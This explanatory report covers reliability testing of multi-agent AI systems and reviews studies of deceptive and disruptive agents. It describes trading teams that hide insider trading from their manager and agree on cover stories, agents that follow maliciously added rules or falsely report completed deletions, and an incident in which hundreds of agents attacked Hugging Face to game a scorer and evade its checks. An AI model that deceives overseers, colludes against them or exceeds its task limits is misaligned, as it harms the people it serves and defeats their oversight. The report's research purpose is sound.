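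The report mostly concerns unreliable agents because it rates them a greater risk to organisations in 2025 than deceptive ones. A deceptive forecaster could start the same cascade by reporting 105,000 on purpose. It could also choose a number just below the limit that triggers a check, where an accidental error would fall only by chance.

### What a small experiment can establish

A group that fails all 20 trials may still have a real chance of success. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates consistent with the observed number of successes. With no successes in n trials, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84).

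| Successes | Trials | Highest success rate in the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 28% |
| 0 | 20 | 16% |
| 0 | 25 | 13% |
| 0 | 200 | 1.9% |

The same calculation applies in reverse to perfect scores. Ten successes in ten trials, as in some of the filtered number games, are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent. An experimenter would need 381 runs without a failure to show that a group succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time.

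These intervals assume independent trials. Twenty stag hunts of five rounds each produce 100 rounds, but an agent that loses trust in round 2 will probably still distrust the others in round 3. Treating the rounds as 100 separate trials would lower the upper limit for zero successes from 16 to 4 per cent and make the result look more certain than it is.

According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers too often base an agent's score on a single run per task and too rarely report how many runs they used. A single run can't show whether the agent would succeed again.

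### Sensitivity to wording

Repeating the same prompt doesn't show whether a different wording would change the result. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each task. They divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, capping the ratio at 1. Models differed widely on this measure, although most handled technical faults well, including tools that returned errors.

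An agent can get a high score and still be sensitive to wording. If rewording makes it fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same, so it scores 1. An average over paraphrases can also hide one bad wording. An agent that scores 90 per cent on four versions of a prompt and 40 per cent on the fifth averages 80 per cent.

The wording of a prompt may affect how much agents in a group trust one another, as well as how well they understand the task. In the stag hunts without a deceiver, two prompts for the same fully connected group produced cooperation rates of 70 and 100 per cent. An experimenter who changed the prompt while adding a deceiver could mistake such a difference for the deceiver's effect.

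### Errors by model judges

Many researchers use a language model as a judge to label messages as deceptive, so the judge's errors affect their results. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared one such judge with the majority view of human annotators. The judge flagged 88.9 per cent of the responses that the majority considered deceptive and 11.4 per cent of the rest. The majority considered 94.4 per cent of the flagged responses deceptive.

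As with detectors of malicious agents, that last figure would be lower if deception were rarer. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a formula that relates the measured rate to the true one:

measured rate = f + (t − f) × true rate,

where t is the share of true cases that the judge flags and f is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. With this judge's error rates, a group that deceives in 5 per cent of its messages would appear to deceive in 15 per cent, and only 29 per cent of the flagged messages would be deceptive. A group that never deceives would appear to do so in 11 per cent. At a true rate of 50 per cent, the errors nearly cancel out.

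Researchers can use the formula to correct a measured rate only if they know the judge's error rates for the kind of messages they are studying. The evidence for those rates is sometimes weak. For the human check in *LH-Deception* (2025), one expert reviewed 16 judgments and disagreed with one. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the true rate of disagreement is 1 to 28 per cent.

A judge may also share the blind spots of the agents it assesses. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because the judges accept wrong answers they would also have given. In a group of identical agents with an identical judge, the agents and the judge could therefore miss the same error.

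A stricter procedure can remove some of these errors. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents whose employers would profit from denying customers what they are owed:

1. Before the conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. If it answers wrongly, the case doesn't count.
2. After the conversation, a judge that claims to have found a lie must quote it.
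3. A program checks that the quoted words appear in the agent's own messages.

The first step helps separate lies from ignorance, and the last prevents the judge from inventing a quotation. But the judge's instructions don't treat leaving out the customer's best option as a false claim, so an agent that misleads by omission would count as honest.

### What a reliability report should state

A reader can't judge a group's reliability from one success rate. The table shows what a fuller report might contain for an invented programming team.

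| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Group | Five copies of one model, one of them the coordinator |
| Number of runs | 40 tasks, eight runs of each in every condition |
| No disruptive agents | 90% average success, with all eight runs successful on 70% of tasks |
| One disruptive agent that hides errors in its code | 72% average success, with all eight runs successful on 40% of tasks |
| Spread between tasks, no disruptive agents | From 25% to 100% |
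| Worst case tested | 45% average success, with the coordinator disruptive |
| Scoring | A program runs the finished code |

The group's score without disruptive agents shows whether a low score comes from sabotage or from a team that was already weak. The worst case and the tolerance threshold each cover only the attacks, the numbers of disruptive agents and the positions of those agents that the experimenters tried.

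The report should also describe how severe the failures were. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most AI agent failures are mild but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time could still cause a disaster in the remaining 1 per cent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also keeps its measures separate, and recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing so that nobody can lower the standard to fit the outcome.

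Separate accuracy figures for different numbers of malicious agents let a user choose a design for the conditions they expect. Begin and colleagues compared their betting groups with groups of ten agents that debated. With one malicious agent, the debaters were right 74 per cent of the time and the bettors 68 per cent. With nine, the debaters fell to 44 per cent and the bettors only to 60 per cent. Debate is therefore the better choice if a user expects one malicious agent among ten, while betting limits the damage if nearly all of them might be malicious.

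## Whether staged deception stands for the real thing

A user who plans for one malicious agent in ten needs some reason to expect it. Most of the experiments can't supply one, because the experimenters put the malicious agent there themselves. El Mir and colleagues wrote a script, Liu and colleagues had a program invert an agent's choices, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues had a strong model coach the uncooperative agent month by month. To get from such results to a warning about groups in ordinary use, a reader has to accept four claims:

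1. The experiment shows how much harm a disruptive agent does, even though someone instructed or programmed it.
2. Agents in ordinary use could behave similarly without such instructions.
3. The honest agents around them would respond as they did in the experiment.
4. The game resembles the work that people give to agents.

### What an instructed deceiver can establish

These experiments were designed to measure how other agents behave when one agent has been told to lie. The lie itself is unsurprising, but nobody told the other agents to keep believing the liar or to stop cooperating with one another.

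Experiments that stage deception measure how much is lost when a deceiver is present, but not how likely that is to happen. The measured loss could also be wrong for an agent that becomes deceptive on its own. A fixed script can understate the harm because it can't adapt once the other agents have caught it. An agent following a stronger model's plan can overstate the harm because it is probably better at sabotage than an agent that is only trying to get more fish.

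### Free-riding without instructions

Agents can overuse shared resources without being told to. In the ordinary GovSim groups that Piatti and colleagues tested, most models took far too much, and none kept the resource from running out in more than 54 per cent of runs across the three versions of the game. Much of this overuse looks like the result of poor reasoning, because stronger models consistently did better. The cooperative GPT-5-mini groups in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' later study never exhausted the resource.

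More reasoning doesn't always help. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a public goods game in which agents could choose whether to join an institution that allowed sanctions against free-riders. Ordinary language models overwhelmingly joined, but most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, stayed out. Their groups had more free-riding, and they earned less both individually and collectively.

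*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) adds a moral cost to the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, so that an agent can earn the most only by acting unethically, such as by breaking a contract or violating a user's privacy. Models didn't consistently choose the ethical action, and the more capable ones weren't generally more ethical. Their choices varied strongly with the type of game and with whether their survival was at stake.

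These results make uninstructed selfishness plausible, but they concern what agents take or contribute. Lying to cover up misconduct needs separate evidence.

### Insider trading by a team of three

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for such lies in a simulated investment firm. Public analysis favors holding a company's shares, but a colleague gives the agent a confidential tip about a merger that would raise the share price. The agent decides whether to buy, then reports its reasons to its manager. If it buys on the tip and hides this, the manager asks directly whether it knew about the merger beforehand.

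A single agent did the whole job in 14,000 runs. In another 14,000, a team of three divided it up. Maya gathered information, Noah recommended a strategy, and Elena made the trade and reported it. The experiment covered seven models, four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure.

| Result | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Bought on the tip | 35.4% of runs | 68.2% of runs |
| Hid the tip in the report | 90.8% of those that bought | 91.4% of those that bought |
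| Kept hiding it when asked | 96.5% of those that hid it | 99.8% of those that hid it |
| Did all three | 31.0% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

The last row is the product of the three rows above it. Teams deceived their manager twice as often mainly because they bought on the tip twice as often. If they had then hidden the tip at the same rates as single agents, their overall rate of persistent deception would still have been about 60 per cent.

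Onyame and colleagues write that no prompt told the agents to trade on the tip or deceive anyone, but a quarter of the runs used a "ruthless" prompt that included the words "Cheat, lie, deceive, break laws". Without those runs, persistent deception calculated from the published rates was about 21 per cent for single agents and 55 per cent for teams, so the gap between them doesn't depend on the instruction to lie.

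It was widest under the strictest instructions. The next table shows persistent deception when missing a profit target would mean layoffs, the firm's closure and possibly the agent's deletion.

| Instructions | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest, obey the law and never trade on inside information | 9% | 80% |
| Manage the portfolio | 28% | 87% |
| Maximise profit | 40% | 92% |
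| Maximise profit by any means, including lies and crime | 68% | 87% |

Teams also seemed harder to deter. Single agents bought on the tip in 45.4 per cent of runs when told that detection was unlikely, and in 22.1 per cent when told that regulators were watching closely. For teams, the rate fell only from 67.5 to 61.5 per cent.

It is less clear that talking to one another caused the difference. Maya's role included passing on private signals that might affect the trade, so the division of labour itself brought the tip to the others' attention. The only single-agent prompt the paper prints in full also includes earlier reasoning in which the agent has already rejected the tip. If the teams' prompts lacked that step, the teams started closer to buying. An experimenter could test whether communication caused the difference by giving a single agent the same brief that Maya writes for her team.

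The size of the effect also varied greatly by model. Persistent deception rose from 23.5 to 75.8 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 44.2 to 46.9 per cent with Gemma 3 12B. All seven models are open-weight and well behind the current best, so the rates are weak evidence about newer systems. A language model judged the runs, but a person who checked 700 of them agreed with every verdict.

Another result suggests that the lies weren't specific to this scenario. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with trading. The teams' rate of persistent deception fell from 62 to 30 per cent, then to 15 per cent after a second stage of training. A general tendency towards honesty therefore carried over from one artificial setting to another, but this doesn't show that it would carry over to real work.

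### When good cooperation is the problem

The trading teams did cooperate. Each member did its part, and the published transcripts show some teams agreeing on a cover story. In one transcript, the agents privately settled on "Deny, deny, deny", then told the manager that the merger had come as a complete surprise. Onyame and colleagues present such coordination only through examples and didn't measure how often it happened.

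This is collusion, because the agents coordinated against the interests of those they served. Most of the measures used for stag hunts and fisheries would record it as a success, because the team completed the trade, its members agreed, and none of them gained at another's expense. But the manager received a false account, the firm faced legal risk, and whoever sold the shares lost the gain from the merger.

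A cooperation score can even count the honest agent as the disruptive one. In one run after the honesty training, Maya and Noah urged Elena to buy, and she refused. Her refusal lowered the group's profit, but she was the only member who protected the lawful management of the manager's portfolio. An experimenter therefore has to decide whose result counts before calling any agent disruptive.

Poor coordination can also protect people from a colluding group. If Noah had misunderstood the tip, or if the three agents had given the manager different stories, the scheme might have failed or been discovered. Better communication of the kind that helps an honest team finish its work would also help this group hide its trade.

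### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents outside games. They gave six agents their own email accounts, files and lasting memory, and connected them to chat servers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

In most of the cases Shapira and colleagues describe, people deceived the agents. The study is therefore mainly evidence about how well-meaning agents respond to deception and whether they pass its effects on to one another. It gives no failure rates because it was designed to find weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists.

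Cooperation worked as intended in several cases. Doug, an agent that had learned to download research papers, tried to teach another agent, Mira, to do the same. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's computer had different software. Mira reported what had gone wrong, Doug suggested alternatives, and one of them worked. In another exchange, one of the two warned that the other was complying with a manipulative request from a researcher, and they agreed on a safety policy.

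Two other agents, Ash and Flux, cooperated very well by the measures of participation and responsiveness, but their cooperation had no useful purpose. A researcher who didn't own either agent asked each to answer whatever the other posted. They kept going for at least nine days and produced about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is little text for nine days, but neither agent had a reason to stop. They also designed a coordination procedure that nobody had requested.

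The case closest to the staged experiments involved a rulebook that Ash had helped to write. A researcher later added harmful rules to it, and Ash followed them. It tried to persuade other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. Without being asked, it also shared the rulebook with another agent, Jarvis, in the same helpful way that Doug had shared its advice on downloading papers. Ash treated the harmful rules as legitimate and had not adopted a hostile goal.

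False reports also arose without any apparent plan to deceive. Ash told a researcher that it had deleted a secret, but the email containing the secret was still in the mailbox. Another agent that relied on Ash's report would have been just as wrong as if Ash had lied.

In Shapira and colleagues' study, however, most of the agents' actions began with a message from a person. The agents rarely pursued goals on their own initiative, even when told to act autonomously. The study therefore adds little evidence that agents turn against a group unprompted.

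### Seven hundred agents in one attack

An incident in July 2026 provides stronger evidence that agents misbehave without being told to. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 ended up sharing a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

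Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents looked together for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the research organisation Redwood Research.

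The agents cooperated in ways that few of the staged games would allow:

- **Division of labour.** One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and others passed parts of their assignments on.
- **Shared conventions.** The agents developed signals for claiming a job, pausing it or vetoing it, though they sometimes still came into conflict.
- **Sacrifice.** Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task in order to gain information for the rest.

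The last of these would count as a generous contribution in a public goods game, since one agent makes the sacrifice and all share the benefit. The sacrifice was sometimes smaller than it looked, because agents acting as recruiters sought out members with little budget left, and some volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Here, the willingness to cooperate that a stag hunt rewards helped draw agents into the misconduct.

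Members of the group also mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and hundreds of them worked on getting round that check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never put the check in place. The agents got the idea from the published description of the test, not from a liar, and the board kept them working together to get round the check. They reached several goals that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, but by the end of the period studied they hadn't found the general method they wanted.

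The rate of misconduct depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were 58 per cent of the agents that used the board. Of 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, some perhaps only briefly. But OpenAI started "tens of thousands" of agents, which means at least 20,000, so the attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of the total. Many of the others may never have found the board, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused to take part.

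This was a security test that went wrong, not agents doing a customer's work, and its subject made hacking a natural thing to try. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and agreed on their questions with the company, which set the dates and could redact non-public information. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The incident is good evidence that agents can organise large-scale misconduct without being told to, but it is not good evidence of how often they will.

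### How honest agents respond outside a game

When a stag hunter discovers a traitor, it can keep hunting the stag or switch to hares. The agents on the message board could also join in the misconduct. Most staged experiments rule this out, because the experimenters choose one disruptive agent and the others keep their original goals. If one agent's misconduct can lead others to join in, experiments with one fixed deceiver may underestimate the loss.

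Honest agents also have better options outside a game, where they can question a message, warn one another or ask a person. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* refused to send other agents a message containing hidden harmful instructions. But in a test after the two weeks, a researcher posing as the owner of the agent Ash invented an emergency about a dangerous man, and Ash emailed the false accusation to its contacts within minutes. An agent's resistance to one kind of deception therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another.

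Most games leave out the people who supervise agents. When a researcher used guilt to make Ash promise to leave its chat server, Ash's owner told it to stay, and it agreed at once. But the owner had earlier shut down Flux by mistake, after seeing two agents reply to each other and fearing an endless loop. A user had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages. Supervision can therefore help a real group recover from a deception that would ruin a staged one, but it can also remove an honest agent over a false alarm.

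### Who sets the rules

How well a game matches real work also depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of control. The Gradient Institute wrote the report for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The last column of the table adds the nearest experiments.

| Level | Who governs the agents | Nearest experiments |
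|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent, as in an internal claims department | The programming teams and the trading teams |
| Federated governance | Several organisations use a shared platform under agreed rules | The stag hunts and fisheries, where agents have their own payoffs but share fixed rules |
| Open environments | No central authority governs the agents, as on the open internet | *Agents of Chaos*, in part, because strangers could contact the agents |

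Experiments with staged deception most closely match a company's internal team of agents. The team's designers can choose the roles, limit who sends messages to whom and remove a bad member, just as an experimenter can. They can also test the team with and without a disruptive agent before deploying the team.

On a shared platform, no organisation can do all of this alone. Reid and colleagues warn that conflicting incentives create new kinds of failure on such platforms. A stag hunt can represent the conflict, but its players can't leave, bring in more agents or dispute the rules. In open environments, failures can spread through populations of agents, and a game with four or five players who all know one another is weak evidence about such failures.

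Reid and colleagues write that better controls depend on closing gaps in methods and infrastructure, including the evaluation of multi-agent systems. One difficulty is getting a baseline for comparison. An experimenter can repeat a stag hunt without the deceiver, but nobody can rerun a week on the open internet with one agent removed. Even with more than a thousand transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the agents' coordination had helped the agents and how much had only distracted them.
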